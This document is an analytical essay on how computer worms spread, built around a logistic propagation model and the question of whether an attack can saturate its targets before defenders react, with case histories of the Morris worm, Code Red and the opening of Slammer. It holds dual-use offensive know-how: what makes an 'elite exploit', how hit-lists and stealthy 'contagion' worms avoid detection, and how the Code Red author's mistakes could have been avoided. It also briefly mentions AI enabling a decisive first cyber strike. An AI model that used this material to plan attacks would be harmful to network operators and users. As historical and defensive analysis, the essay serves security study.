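# Fast-Spreading Computer Worms and Whether One Cyberattack Can Reach Its Targets Before Defenders React

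## How worms spread, and what it means to outrun the defence

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without any human action. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, trace the word to 1982, when two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory took it from the "tapeworm" in a John Brunner novel. Their worm was harmless and did maintenance on a local network. A virus is similar to a worm but spreads more slowly. According to Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, a virus attaches itself to a file and needs some action by a user to spread, while the fastest worms attack services that are always on and start running as soon as they arrive.

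A worm gets into a machine through a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make software do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working technique or code that uses the flaw. Software makers fix flaws by issuing patches, and a machine with the patch installed is safe from that exploit. If no patch exists when an attacker first uses the flaw, the vulnerability is a zero-day. A worm's payload is whatever it does to a machine apart from spreading.

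Few exploits are good enough to drive a large worm. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, define an "elite exploit" as one that spreads without user interaction, lets the attacker run code remotely with high privileges, and works against widely used software. They consider developing such an exploit the main bottleneck in building a destructive worm.

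Even a very good exploit works only on the vulnerable population, meaning the machines that have the flaw, lack the patch and are within the attack's reach. This is usually a small part of all machines. Code Red, a 2001 worm, infected about 360,000 computers. Weaver and colleagues compare that with an estimated ten million running the software it attacked, which puts the infected share under 4 percent. They add that the 360,000 may have been essentially every vulnerable machine open to the internet.

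### Why the first use might have to win

Using an exploit tends to reveal it. Defenders who notice the attack can study it and fix the vulnerability, and the exploit may then stop working. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this problem with two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that a capability will still work next time if its owner uses it now, and Persistence is the chance that it will still work if its owner holds it back. In the paper's worked example, a die roll sets the stakes each year and Persistence is 0.8. The owner does best to wait for a roll of three or more if Stealth is only 0.1, but to use the capability every year if Stealth is 0.8.

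A single-use capability is one whose Stealth is close to zero. This leads to what can be called the decisive-blow requirement, the claim that an attacker who relies on such a capability must win with the first use. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might become so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that it made such a win possible, through a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back with cyberattacks of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's notion of a decisive strategic advantage is more demanding, since it requires a lead large enough for complete world domination.

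The requirement rests on assumptions that can be wrong. An attacker may have several exploits and lose only one, and defenders may be slow. According to Hall and Rowe's *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, a cyberweapon stops working only after the target has detected the attack, found the flaw behind it, taken the weapon apart to learn its signatures, and written and installed a patch. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days for a zero-day attack, which is long enough to use an exploit more than once. *A Matter of Time*, an article on how cyberweapons decay, nevertheless argues that they differ from other weapons in kind as well as in degree, because their power to do harm is so temporary.

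The single-use assumption is fairly safe for a fast worm. Weaver and colleagues point out that a machine suddenly contacting thousands of unfamiliar machines looks nothing like normal traffic, so a worm that spreads by searching widely is easy to notice. The attacker gives up secrecy for speed, which is worthwhile only if one release can reach nearly all of its targets before anyone stops it. A simple model can provide a first estimate of whether it can.

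### The random-scanning model

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled a worm that picks addresses at random and attacks whatever it finds there. Suppose that N machines are vulnerable and that at time t a fraction a of them carry the worm. Let K be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds and takes over per hour at the very start, when almost none of the others carry the worm yet. Later, some of its hits land on machines that already have it, so its useful rate drops to K(1 − a). There are Na infected machines at work. In a short interval dt they therefore add

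N da = (N a) × K(1 − a) × dt

new infections. Dividing both sides by N and by dt gives

da/dt = K a(1 − a).

To solve this, gather the terms in a on one side, so that da/(a(1 − a)) = K dt, and integrate. The result is ln(a/(1 − a)) = K(t − T), where T is a constant that fixes when the outbreak happens. Solving for a gives

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))).

This is the logistic curve, which epidemiologists have long used to model the spread of disease in a finite population. Early on, growth is close to exponential, and the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2/K hours. At t = T, half of the vulnerable machines carry the worm. After that, growth slows because fewer scans find a vulnerable machine that isn't already infected.

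K follows from how fast the worm searches. IPv4, the numbering scheme in which these worms look for targets, has 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. One random scan hits a vulnerable machine with probability N/2^32. A machine that sends s scans per second therefore starts out with

K = sN/2^32

successes per second, or 3,600 times that per hour. Zou, Towsley and Gong (2006), in *On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies*, arrive at the same place from the other end. They begin with the chance that one infected machine hits one particular address in a short interval, which gives a rate of s/2^32 for each pair of machines, and multiplying by the N possible victims gives K.

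The time to saturation now takes two lines. If the worm starts on one machine, then a = 1/N at time zero and a/(1 − a) = 1/(N − 1), so KT = ln(N − 1). At 90 percent, a/(1 − a) = 0.9/0.1 = 9, so K(t − T) = ln 9. Adding the two gives

t = (ln(N − 1) + ln 9)/K.

N enters this formula only through its logarithm, because a worm multiplies. While few of the vulnerable machines are infected, each doubling takes almost the same time, whether from ten machines to twenty or from 1,000 to 2,000. A population ten times as large therefore adds only about 3.3 of these early doublings. At K = 2.51 per hour, saturating 300,000 machines takes 5.9 hours, and saturating three million takes about 55 minutes longer.

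That holds for a fixed K, but a random scanner's K rises with N, because more scans succeed when there are more vulnerable machines. At a given scan rate, a larger population is therefore infected sooner than a smaller one, as these values from the formulas show.

| Scans per second (s) | Vulnerable machines (N) | K per hour | Doubling time | Time to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 0.25 | 2.8 hours | 50 hours |
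| 10 | 300,000 | 2.5 | 17 minutes | 5.9 hours |
| 10 | 3,000,000 | 25 | 1.7 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 100 | 300,000 | 25 | 1.7 minutes | 35 minutes |

Staniford and colleagues checked the model against a simulation that used the numbers in the second row. The simulated outbreak fitted a logistic curve with K = 2.6, close to the formula's 2.5, and reached its halfway point after 5.5 hours, compared with the formula's 5.0. The half-hour difference is unsurprising because chance early in the outbreak shifts the whole curve.

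The early infections take most of the time. In the second row, the worm needs about 3.7 of its 5.9 hours to infect the first 10,000 machines, a thirtieth of the total. Staniford and colleagues saw that an attacker could skip most of that wait by starting from a prepared list of likely targets, and they went on to describe theoretical worms based on this idea.

### What the model leaves out

The derivation holds N constant, so it assumes that nobody patches, unplugs or switches off a machine while the worm is spreading. It also assumes that every infected machine stays infected and has the same K, whatever its processor or network connection. Any machine can reach any other without being blocked by a firewall, and the worm's random numbers must be properly random.

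Several of these assumptions overstate the worm's spread. Zou and colleagues, whose own formula also omits human countermeasures and network congestion, note that countermeasures matter most against a slow worm and congestion matters most for a fast one, which can choke the links it travels on. An earlier paper, *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002), included both factors. Its model let machines drop out through patching and filtering, and lowered the infection rate as routers became overloaded. The paper concluded that Code Red had infected roughly 60 percent of the vulnerable machines online at a time when the simple model showed it close to saturation.

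Other things the model omits help the attacker. Some worms favour nearby addresses, where vulnerable machines often cluster, and a worm that gets past one firewall can spread through the private network behind it. The model also leaves out chance. Rohloff and Basar observe that random scanning is a matter of chance, but that the equation goes back to Kermack and McKendrick's work on biological epidemics in 1927, when the computing power for modelling chance was extremely limited. Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulated outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours the average outbreak had infected 55 percent of the vulnerable machines, but the 95th percentile was 80 percent. They judged defences against that faster case, arguing that a system built for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

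The formula is best read as an estimate of how quickly a worm that scans at random could infect nearly all its targets if nothing slowed it. It predicts the early stage of an outbreak more accurately than the late stage.

### The test: saturation against reaction

Moore and colleagues define reaction time as the time needed to detect the attack, pass the information to everyone taking part in the defence, and switch on the block. Counting from the moment of release, an attack escapes the defence if

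saturation time < detection time + response time.

A block is a filter or disconnection that stops the worm from travelling, even if it doesn't fix the vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues note that designing and testing a patch usually takes days. A patch that does not yet exist when a fast worm is released will therefore come too late to affect the spread.

The logistic curve makes the test nearly all or nothing. If defenders perfectly block the worm in the second row everywhere at once, three hours after its release, it will have infected under 1 percent of the vulnerable machines. If they block it at four hours, it will have infected 7 percent, at five hours 49 percent and at six hours 92 percent. A worm with ten times the K reaches the same levels at 18, 24, 30 and 36 minutes, so the delay that separates a good outcome from a terrible one shrinks from two hours to about twelve minutes.

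Defenders could also try to clean up infected machines faster than the worm spreads. In the version of the epidemic equation that accounts for this, the outbreak grows only if K is larger than the rate at which defenders remove infected machines. At K = 2.5 per hour, they would have to take each machine out of action within 24 minutes of its infection, on average, to stop the growth. No human team does that for hundreds of thousands of computers owned by other people.

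An attacker can get around the test by avoiding notice. Staniford and colleagues described "contagion" worms, which travel only along connections that users make anyway. They thought such a worm could arguably take over more than ten million machines. It would spread more slowly, but speed would matter less because defenders might not detect it for a long time.

### Reach, effect and duration

Whether saturating the vulnerable machines deals an opponent a decisive blow depends on three separate facts. Reach is the share of the important targets that the attack gets to, effect is what happens to each of them, and duration is how long they take to recover. Accounts of cyberattacks often conflate these and treat a large number of infected machines as a large defeat.

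An attack can spread to many computers without reaching a company's most important systems. The attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, spread to 30,000 workstations but did not reach the critical systems that move oil, which ran on isolated networks. The clean-up was complete within four days.

According to Axelrod and Iliev, Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges, which were the machines its makers wanted to hit. The plant seems to have repaired the damage within two months, and the operation probably delayed the enrichment programme by about six months.

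A worm's effect depends on its payload. Weaver and colleagues surveyed the worms known by 2003 and found that by far the most common kind had no payload, or one that did not work. They explain that a worm can still spread with a bug in its payload, but not with one in its spreading code. Worms without a working payload still caused trouble through the traffic they generated.

Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004) reports that Weaver and Paxson speculated that a destructive worm could, in a plausible worst case, do $50 billion or more in direct economic damage. The estimate assumes that the worm spreads widely, through services common to Microsoft Windows, and carries a highly destructive payload. They considered a worm that wipes disks and overwrites the built-in software a computer needs to start up, which would increase the damage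 and lengthen recovery.

Mitre's first strike would have to reach nearly every system the victim could retaliate with, disable those systems completely, and keep them down for as long as retaliation would matter. The logistic model covers only the first requirement, and only for systems in the vulnerable population.

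## The Morris worm, 1988

In late 1988 the Internet connected about 60,000 computers, and most of its users were researchers. On the evening of Wednesday 2 November someone released a worm on it, and by the next morning thousands of machines were running copies. Eugene Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, calls this the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. He was a computer scientist at Purdue University, where the worm infected machines he used, and he set up a mailing list that became one of the main channels for the response. Three days after the release, the *New York Times* identified the worm's author as Robert T. Morris, a student at Cornell University.

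### How the worm found and entered machines

A worm that guessed addresses at random would have spread slowly on such a small network. With 60,000 computers among some 4.3 billion possible addresses, only about one guess in 72,000 would have hit a computer of any kind. If 6,000 machines were vulnerable and each infected machine made ten guesses per second, the logistic formula gives about nine days to infect 90 percent of the vulnerable machines.

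*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how each new copy of Morris's worm read the files and network tables of the computer it had infected and listed the other machines that computer dealt with as targets. The worm guessed addresses only on networks to which the infected computer was directly attached. The everyday links between research sites were enough to carry it across the country in an evening.

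*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists four ways the worm got into computers. Two were flaws in widely used programs, one that delivered mail and one that gave out information about a machine's users. The worm also guessed passwords by trying people's names and lists of common words. Some sites reported that it had quickly broken more than half of their passwords, according to Spafford. The fourth way was a feature that let people move between trusted machines without typing a password.

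Despite all these routes, the program could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers using versions of Unix derived from Berkeley's. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts on its machines in twelve hours, but none of those machines was susceptible.

### Overload and loss of control

People noticed the worm because it kept infecting machines that already had it. Morris had tried to limit this by having each new copy normally check for another copy on the same machine. If it found one, one of the two would eventually quit. Spafford gives several reasons why this failed. One copy in seven skipped the check and kept running, a copy that was due to quit did much of its password guessing first, and the check itself could fail on a heavily loaded machine.

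As copies piled up, machines slowed down or stopped. The load average, a measure of how many programs are waiting for the processor, reached 100 on one machine at the University of Utah. Machines of that type normally stayed below 10 outside working hours. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load average of 68. On Thursday morning, Spafford's machines were so slow that he couldn't read the warnings in his mail. He blamed a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

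Spafford thinks the one-in-seven rule may have been meant to keep defenders from planting a fake copy to make the real ones quit. If so, a measure meant to protect the worm also exposed it. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have stayed undetected for weeks.

Morris also had no way to call the worm off, because the program had no mechanism to halt its spread. During the night he phoned Andy Sudduth at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 am with three steps for stopping the infection. The warning was almost useless because it took so long to arrive. In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) traced its route to their own site, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and found that it spent 20 hours stuck at one relay and another six on the rest of the journey.

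Morris's intent is less clear. Spafford declined to guess at a motive but thought an accidental release unlikely, because starting the program required a complicated command and the code included steps to avoid identification and capture.

### The first two days

The launch time in this table comes from Cornell's mail logs, as Eichin and Rochlis report them. The other times are Spafford's, and he warns that clocks had drifted and machines had crashed, so they are approximate.

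| Eastern Standard Time | Hours after launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 5:02 pm | 0 | The worm starts on a machine at Cornell |
| 9:00 pm | 4 | Stanford discovers the worm on its machines |
| 10:04 pm | 5 | The worm enters Berkeley's gateway machine, where two staff soon notice the unusual load |
| 11:40 pm | 7 | Berkeley researchers identify two of its routes and begin shutting off network services |
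| Thursday, 2:38 am | 10 | Peter Yee warns a mailing list that the network is under attack |
| 5:54 am | 13 | Keith Bostic of Berkeley sends out a fix for the mail program |
| 11:30 am | 18 | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the mail links between Arpanet, a research network, and Milnet, a military one |
| 2:50 pm | 22 | Purdue staff find the worm again on machines with the mail fix |
| 7:19 pm | 26 | Bostic sends patches for both program flaws, but they arrive corrupted |
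| 9:20 pm | 28 | Purdue staff confirm a simple way to block infection and publish it |
| Friday, 5:00 am | 36 | An MIT group finishes reconstructing the worm's source code |
| 5:20 pm | 48 | Bostic sends a final set of patches |

Eichin and Rochlis give different times for some of these events. They put the patches for both flaws at 10:18 pm on Thursday, three hours later than Spafford does. They also report a dispute over where the worm started. Some people believed that Morris launched it on a machine at MIT by logging in from Cornell.

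Nobody recorded how the number of infected machines grew, so the logistic curve can't be fitted to this outbreak, but the average doubling time can be estimated. GAO says the worm had infected thousands of computers by early Thursday morning, about twelve hours after the launch. Growing from one machine to 1,000 takes ten doublings, and growing to 6,000 takes between twelve and thirteen. Either way, the number doubled about once an hour on average, so the uncertainty about the final total hardly affects the estimate. The worm was still entering new sites on Thursday morning, including Purdue at about 4 am and the Georgia Institute of Technology at about 7 am.

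### Where the 6,000 figure comes from

The usual claim is that the worm infected about 6,000 machines, or 10 percent of the Internet. Tom's Hardware, for example, repeats it in *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out and sparked*.

Eichin and Rochlis were at MIT, where the figure of 6,000 infected machines originated. On Thursday night a Boston television crew interviewed James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, two of the people in charge of the university's computing. They said that the Internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Some reporters explained that applying this rate to the whole Internet gave 6,000 machines, but many printed only the total. Eichin and Rochlis call the infection rate "a pure guess" that seemed reasonable at the time. The programmer Paul Graham describes the same calculation in a note to an essay about the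 press, and says he was there when someone made up the number (Graham (2005), in *The Submarine*).

The estimate's figure of 60,000 machines is fairly reliable. Spafford takes it from a presentation to Internet engineers in October 1988, the month before the attack. The 10 percent figure is poorly supported even for MIT, and GAO points out that the proportion of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet told GAO that the true total was probably between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford writes that the worm affected less than 5 percent of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000.

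However, Eichin and Rochlis quote a message from Stanford according to which the worm reached most of the campus's Unix machines, with a figure of about 2,500 beside the claim. If the worm infected most of 2,500 computers at one university, the Harvard researcher's range looks low.

The number of infected machines will probably never be settled. As Graham notes, people got rid of the worm by restarting their machines, which erased the traces. "A few thousand" is a fair description, and 6,000 is better read as a possible upper figure than as a count. Nobody counted the vulnerable machines either, so even if the worm did infect 10 percent of the Internet, that figure would not show how close it came to infecting every machine it could. The worm could also miss many machines at a site it reached. SRI International, a research institute in California, shut down over 120 machines in one of its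 centres on Thursday and found the worm on between a third and a half of them.

### The defence, and the cost of disconnecting

University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm. By early Thursday morning, people at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies and begun to analyse them. Bostic's first message did not depend on understanding the whole program. Besides the mail fix, it advised sites to rename standard programming tools that the worm needed to assemble itself on a new machine. Eichin and Rochlis consider this very wise because it also worked against routes of infection that nobody had yet discovered.

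Sites that applied only the mail fix remained exposed to the worm's other routes, as Purdue found out on Thursday afternoon. Spafford adds that people at several sites, including Berkeley and MIT, had known for more than twelve hours that the mail fix was not enough but had not told everyone else.

Communication problems caused much of the delay. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the second program flaw at about eight on Thursday morning, but his message about it went unread for more than twelve hours. People at Purdue, MIT and the University of Rochester each had to work it out for themselves that evening. A mail error then kept Purdue's explanation from leaving the university.

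Many sites disconnected from the Internet when they found the worm. This was a sensible way to stop it coming back, and GAO judged it effective in the short run, but it also delayed the fixes, which travelled over the same network. A disconnected site could not receive them, and if it relayed mail for other sites, it could delay theirs too. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning took nearly thirteen hours to reach the University of Maryland.

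At 3:10 am, MIT's Media Lab announced that it would accept no outside mail until someone found a way to kill the worm and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". MIT as a whole and Berkeley never cut their outside connections, so the two groups could exchange reconstructed code on Friday morning. Many administrators elsewhere first learned what had hit their systems from newspapers or television.

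Some disconnections also came too late to keep the worm out. When the Defense Communications Agency closed the links between Arpanet and Milnet, the worm had already been inside the Army's Ballistics Research Laboratory for almost twelve hours. The links stayed closed until late Friday morning.

### The founding of CERT

On 8 November about 50 people met at the National Computer Security Center to review the incident. According to Spafford, they concluded that the worm was stopped quickly almost entirely because of personal contacts among Unix experts, and that no formal mechanism had played much part. Users similarly complained to GAO that they had not known whom to tell about the worm, or which of several conflicting fixes to trust.

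The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created Arpanet, responded by founding the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). Two DARPA staff members, Scherlis and Squires, had spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating efforts during the outbreak. According to Communications of the ACM, they then wrote a memo proposing a team on duty around the clock. Claims Journal (2015) reports that DARPA's deputy director for research and the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed on 14 November to set up CERT in Pittsburgh.

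Spafford gives a different account, in which a separate break-in on 29 November prompted DARPA to act. The two accounts may describe different stages, since DARPA (1988) did not announce the team until December. GAO's mid-November date supports the account with the earlier decision.

CERT began with a coordination centre of five people and more than 100 specialists who had agreed to be on call. Its job was to share information about flaws and fixes and coordinate responses to emergencies. It could recommend measures to sites but had no authority to require them.

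### Damage and recovery

The worm spread faster than people could respond. It had infected thousands of machines by about the time the first fix went out, thirteen hours after the launch. Patches for both program flaws took at least another thirteen hours, and many sites did not receive them until Friday. GAO reports that most sites had eliminated the worm by Friday evening. Most machines were back on the Internet by the following Tuesday, but a few sites stayed off for more than three weeks because they doubted their systems were safe.

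Recovery was this quick because the worm did not delete or alter files. GAO found that the main losses were computing time and the hours staff spent getting machines running again. NASA's Ames Research Center put its loss at $72,500, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put its loss at $100,000. The Harvard researcher estimated the loss for the whole Internet at $100,000 to $10 million, but the low end must be too low because the losses at those two sites alone add up to more.

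The files survived because the worm's author had not written it to destroy them. Experts told GAO that a few changes would have let it erase files on the machines it infected. The MIT group withheld its reconstructed source code on the grounds that anyone could have added a destructive line or two and released the worm again. Patches would have arrived just as late against a version that wiped disks, and they would not have restored the data.

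## Code Red, 2001

*Addressing the Threat of Internet Worms* (Paxson, 2005) reports that for almost thirteen years after the Morris worm, no other worm infected a comparable share of the Internet. Code Red did so in July 2001, by attacking Microsoft's Internet Information Services (IIS), a web server program. Researchers were already monitoring large blocks of unused Internet addresses when the worm appeared, so they could record its growth almost minute by minute.

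Code Red was not a zero-day attack, because the flaw it exploited was already public. The security company eEye Digital Security published the flaw on 18 June, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002, *Code-Red*). Owners of IIS machines had 23 days to install the patch before the version that spread widely came out.

### A fixed list and a random one

The first version appeared on 12 or 13 July, depending on the source. Two eEye analysts analyzed it overnight and named it after the soft drink they were drinking to stay awake.

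Each infected machine ran 99 searches for new victims in parallel, using addresses from a random-number generator. Such a generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called its seed. The worm used the same set of seeds on every machine, so they all tried the same addresses in the same order.

New copies were almost useless because each started at the top of the lists, where older copies had already infected every machine they could. Only the copies furthest down the lists reached fresh addresses, so the number of infected machines grew linearly instead of doubling. Meinel (2002), in *Code Red*, puts the total at about 10,000 servers by 17 July.

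The mistake also helped researchers trace the worm. Moore and colleagues monitored a block containing 1/256 of all Internet addresses, and 23 of the worm's early targets fell inside it. The first three machines to probe those addresses were not on the worm's lists, which suggests that someone had planted the worm on them. Two seemed to be in the United States and one in China.

A second version, which used a different seed on each machine, began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. CAIDA, the San Diego Internet measurement group that provided much of this data, calls the change seemingly minor. By midnight UTC the worm had infected more than 359,000 machines, with new infections peaking at over 2,000 a minute.

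### The model against the record

Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to the hourly number of probes arriving at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and found K = 1.8 per hour. With 360,000 vulnerable machines and one infected machine at the start, the time to 90 percent is

t = (ln 359,999 + ln 9)/1.8 = (12.8 + 2.2)/1.8 ≈ 8.3 hours.

The same calculation gives 7.1 hours to infect half of the machines. If the worm started spreading at 10:00 UTC, it would have reached that point just after 17:00. The curve fitted to the probes gives 16:54. The agreement is partly luck, because the start time is approximate and nobody knows how many machines the attacker infected first.

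The fit also implies a scanning rate. Turning the formula for K around gives

s = (K/3,600) × 2^32/N = 0.0005 × 4.29 billion/360,000 ≈ 6 scans per second.

This rate was shared among 99 searches, so each one tried an address about every 16 or 17 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the searches were so slow because each had to wait for an address to reply, or give up on it, before trying another.

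Moore, Shannon and Brown observed a higher rate, about 11 probes per second, which would make K about 3.3. But they fitted K = 1.6 to their own data, so their paper contains the discrepancy too. One likely reason is that many vulnerable machines were switched off at any given moment, and scans had no effect on them while they were off. In August the number of active infections rose at about 8 am local time and fell as people went home. Moore and colleagues suspect that these machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

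The doubling times also differ. With K = 1.8, infections doubled every 23 minutes early on, and with K = 1.6, every 26 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* gives 37 minutes without showing how the figure was calculated. It cannot have come from the slower August outbreak, in which infections doubled about every 59 minutes. The figure may be 1/K mislabeled as the doubling time. 1/K is the time in which early infections multiply by e, or about 2.7, and it is 37.5 minutes for K = 1.6. This is only a guess, though David Moore and Colleen Shannon worked on both papers, which makes such a mix-up more plausible. The published fits support a doubling time of 23 to 26 minutes.

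Researchers disagree about how close the worm came to infecting every vulnerable machine. Staniford and colleagues note that the number of active copies stopped rising a few hours before the worm shut itself off at midnight UTC, and conclude that it had found most of the machines it was going to find. Zou and colleagues instead estimate that it had infected roughly 60 percent of vulnerable machines.

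### Warnings that arrived at the halfway point

Official warnings came too late to affect the spread much. Nextgov's *White House foils computer worm* (2001) reports that the federal government's incident response centre and the FBI's infrastructure protection centre issued advisories on the afternoon of 19 July, well after many private organisations had. In Washington time, the fitted curve reaches 50 percent at 12:54 pm and 90 percent shortly after 2 pm.

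Even people who knew what to do could be too late to protect their own machines. Restarting a computer removed the worm, which lived only in memory, but an unpatched computer could catch it again as soon as it was back online. Near saturation, the model gives an average wait of 1/K, or about half an hour, before the next successful hit. Many machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports that it also infected Microsoft's own Windows update site.

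### The flood that missed the White House

Code Red spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, then switched to flooding the White House website with traffic until it went dormant on the 28th. The first flood was due at midnight UTC on 19 July, or 8 pm in Washington, as ABC News' *'Code Red' Virus Aims at Whitehouse.gov* (2001) reported the next day.

The attack on the White House website failed because of two choices by the worm's author. The worm contained the site's numerical address instead of its name, and it checked that a machine was answering there before it attacked. White House staff moved the site to a neighbouring address, changing the last number from 91 to 92. They also had traffic to the old address discarded, according to *Re*, a message to a mailing list for network operators (Woodfield, 2001). The worm could not connect and went dormant. Jimmy Kuo of the antivirus company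 McAfee, who helped with the defence, told Meinel that the public noticed nothing.

So a worm that had taken over a few hundred thousand machines in a day did not achieve its stated purpose. The defenders needed to change one address and had until the evening to do it, whereas stopping the spread would have meant fixing machines all over the world within hours. They also had advance notice. By most accounts the first version already contained the same flood, and analysts had been studying that version for six days. (Staniford and colleagues instead describe the flood as new in the second version.)

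A more careful attacker could have avoided both mistakes, and Woodfield expected the next worm of this type to be free of them. Moore and Shannon add that Code Red could easily have corrupted data or reformatted hard drives. Changing the White House's address would not have prevented that damage.

The spreading itself still caused trouble. Printers, routers and modems that the worm could not infect crashed or restarted when it probed them. Keith Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, told Congress that the Defense Department had reportedly shut its public websites briefly and that part of the Treasury had disconnected from the Internet (Rhodes (2001), in *Information Security*). He cited a consulting firm's estimate of over $2.4 billion in costs for lost productivity and for cleaning and inspecting machines.

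Few of the infected machines were obviously important. Moore and colleagues found 213 with US government names and 136 with military ones, although about half of all infected machines had no identifying name. Much of the rest belonged to home and small-business users.

### The August return as a measure of repair

Most copies stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July, but a few infected machines with wrongly set clocks kept spreading the worm. These machines were enough to restart the outbreak on 1 August, when the date allowed every copy to spread again. That evening, Staniford (2001) reported in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* that the worm had again infected nearly all its targets, this time with K = 0.7.

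The drop in K can be used to estimate how many machines people had fixed. The worm's code had not changed, so if each copy scanned at the same rate as before, K should have fallen in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines. K fell from 1.8 to 0.7, or 39 percent of its earlier value, which implies that about 140,000 of the original 360,000 machines were still vulnerable. By this estimate, about 61 percent had stopped being vulnerable in the 11 days between outbreaks. Staniford and colleagues give a more cautious figure of slightly more than half.

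Moore, Shannon and Brown's data allow three other estimates. Each day from 24 July, they tested 10,000 randomly chosen machines that had been infected in July to see whether the owners had installed the patch. They also counted infected addresses and new infections on 1 August. The peak rate of new infections should be proportional to the square of the vulnerable population, because halving that population halves both the number of machines scanning and the chance that each scan finds a vulnerable machine.

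| Measure | 19 July | 1 August | Share apparently fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate K, per hour | 1.8 | 0.7 | 61 percent |
| Peak rate of new infections | 2,000 a minute | 500 a minute | 50 percent |
| July's victims with the patch | None | 32 percent | 32 percent |
| Infected addresses seen that day | 359,000 | 275,000 | 23 percent |

The two lower figures probably understate the repair. The patch survey covers only machines that answered, so it misses those that owners had taken offline or that Internet providers had shielded by blocking web traffic. Address counts can include the same computer several times if it gets a new address each time it connects. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw two million infected addresses but never more than 143,000 active in any ten minutes, which is close to the 140,000 implied by the drop in K.

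The two higher figures may be overestimates, because congestion or filtering might have slowed the worm's scanning without anyone fixing a machine. The July peak is also uncertain, because the researchers lost their best data source around then. Still, about half of the vulnerable machines, or somewhat more, were probably out of the worm's reach by 1 August, and patches probably accounted for only part of this.

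Even by the highest estimate, defenders fixed machines far more slowly than the worm infected them. If they fixed 61 percent of the vulnerable machines in 11 days, they fixed about 0.36 percent of the remaining ones each hour. In July, each infected machine initially produced 1.8 new infections an hour, about 500 times that rate. Fixing half of the machines slowed the second outbreak, but the worm still infected most of the others in a day.

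News coverage was heavy and people knew the worm would return on 1 August, but the publicity had surprisingly little effect on patching. The share of machines patched rose by an average of only 1.5 percent a day in the last week of July, and doubled from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm had started spreading again. By 14 August, owners had patched about 66 percent of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60 percent in the United States, but only 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China. Moore and colleagues think warnings were not reaching people who did not speak English.

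### Reusing the same flaw

On 4 August someone released Code Red II, an unrelated worm that exploited the same IIS flaw. It installed a backdoor that let anyone who knew about it control the machine. Restarting the computer did not remove the backdoor, and Rhodes advised owners to reformat the disk and reinstall everything.

This was almost seven weeks after eEye had published the flaw and more than two weeks after the July outbreak had shown how dangerous it was. The exploit had lost some of its value because fewer machines were vulnerable, but much of that value remained. An attacker with a similar exploit might not have to succeed on the first use, at least against owners this slow to patch. A victim that patched its important machines first would leave much less for a second attack to hit.

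Nimda, released on 18 September 2001, spread in several ways at once. It attacked IIS servers through a different flaw, emailed itself to addresses it found on infected machines, copied itself to shared network folders, and altered web pages so that they could infect visitors. It also used the backdoors left by Code Red II. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Nimda's probes rose from almost none to nearly 100 per second within half an hour. Email was particularly useful for getting past firewalls, because many of them let mail through and relied on mail servers to remove anything harmful. Those servers often recognised malicious programs by known signatures, and no signature for Nimda existed in the first minutes or hours.

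## SQL Slammer and Witty, 2003 and 2004

A worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, infected most of its victims in about ten minutes, compared with the eight hours or so that Code Red had taken eighteen months earlier. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, which was Friday evening on the US west coast. It attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server and a related product, the SQL Server Desktop Engine.

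In July 2002, David Litchfield of Next Generation Security Software found the flaw that Slammer later exploited. Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public, so owners had about six months to protect their machines, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* puts the number of infected machines at 75,000 or more.

### Why Slammer could scan so fast

Slammer and Code Red both guessed addresses at random, but Code Red had to open a connection to each address it tried, so it spent nearly all its search time waiting for replies. Researchers call such a worm latency-limited because its speed is limited by latency, the delay before a reply. Running more searches in parallel speeds up the worm only up to a point, because each search uses memory and processor time.

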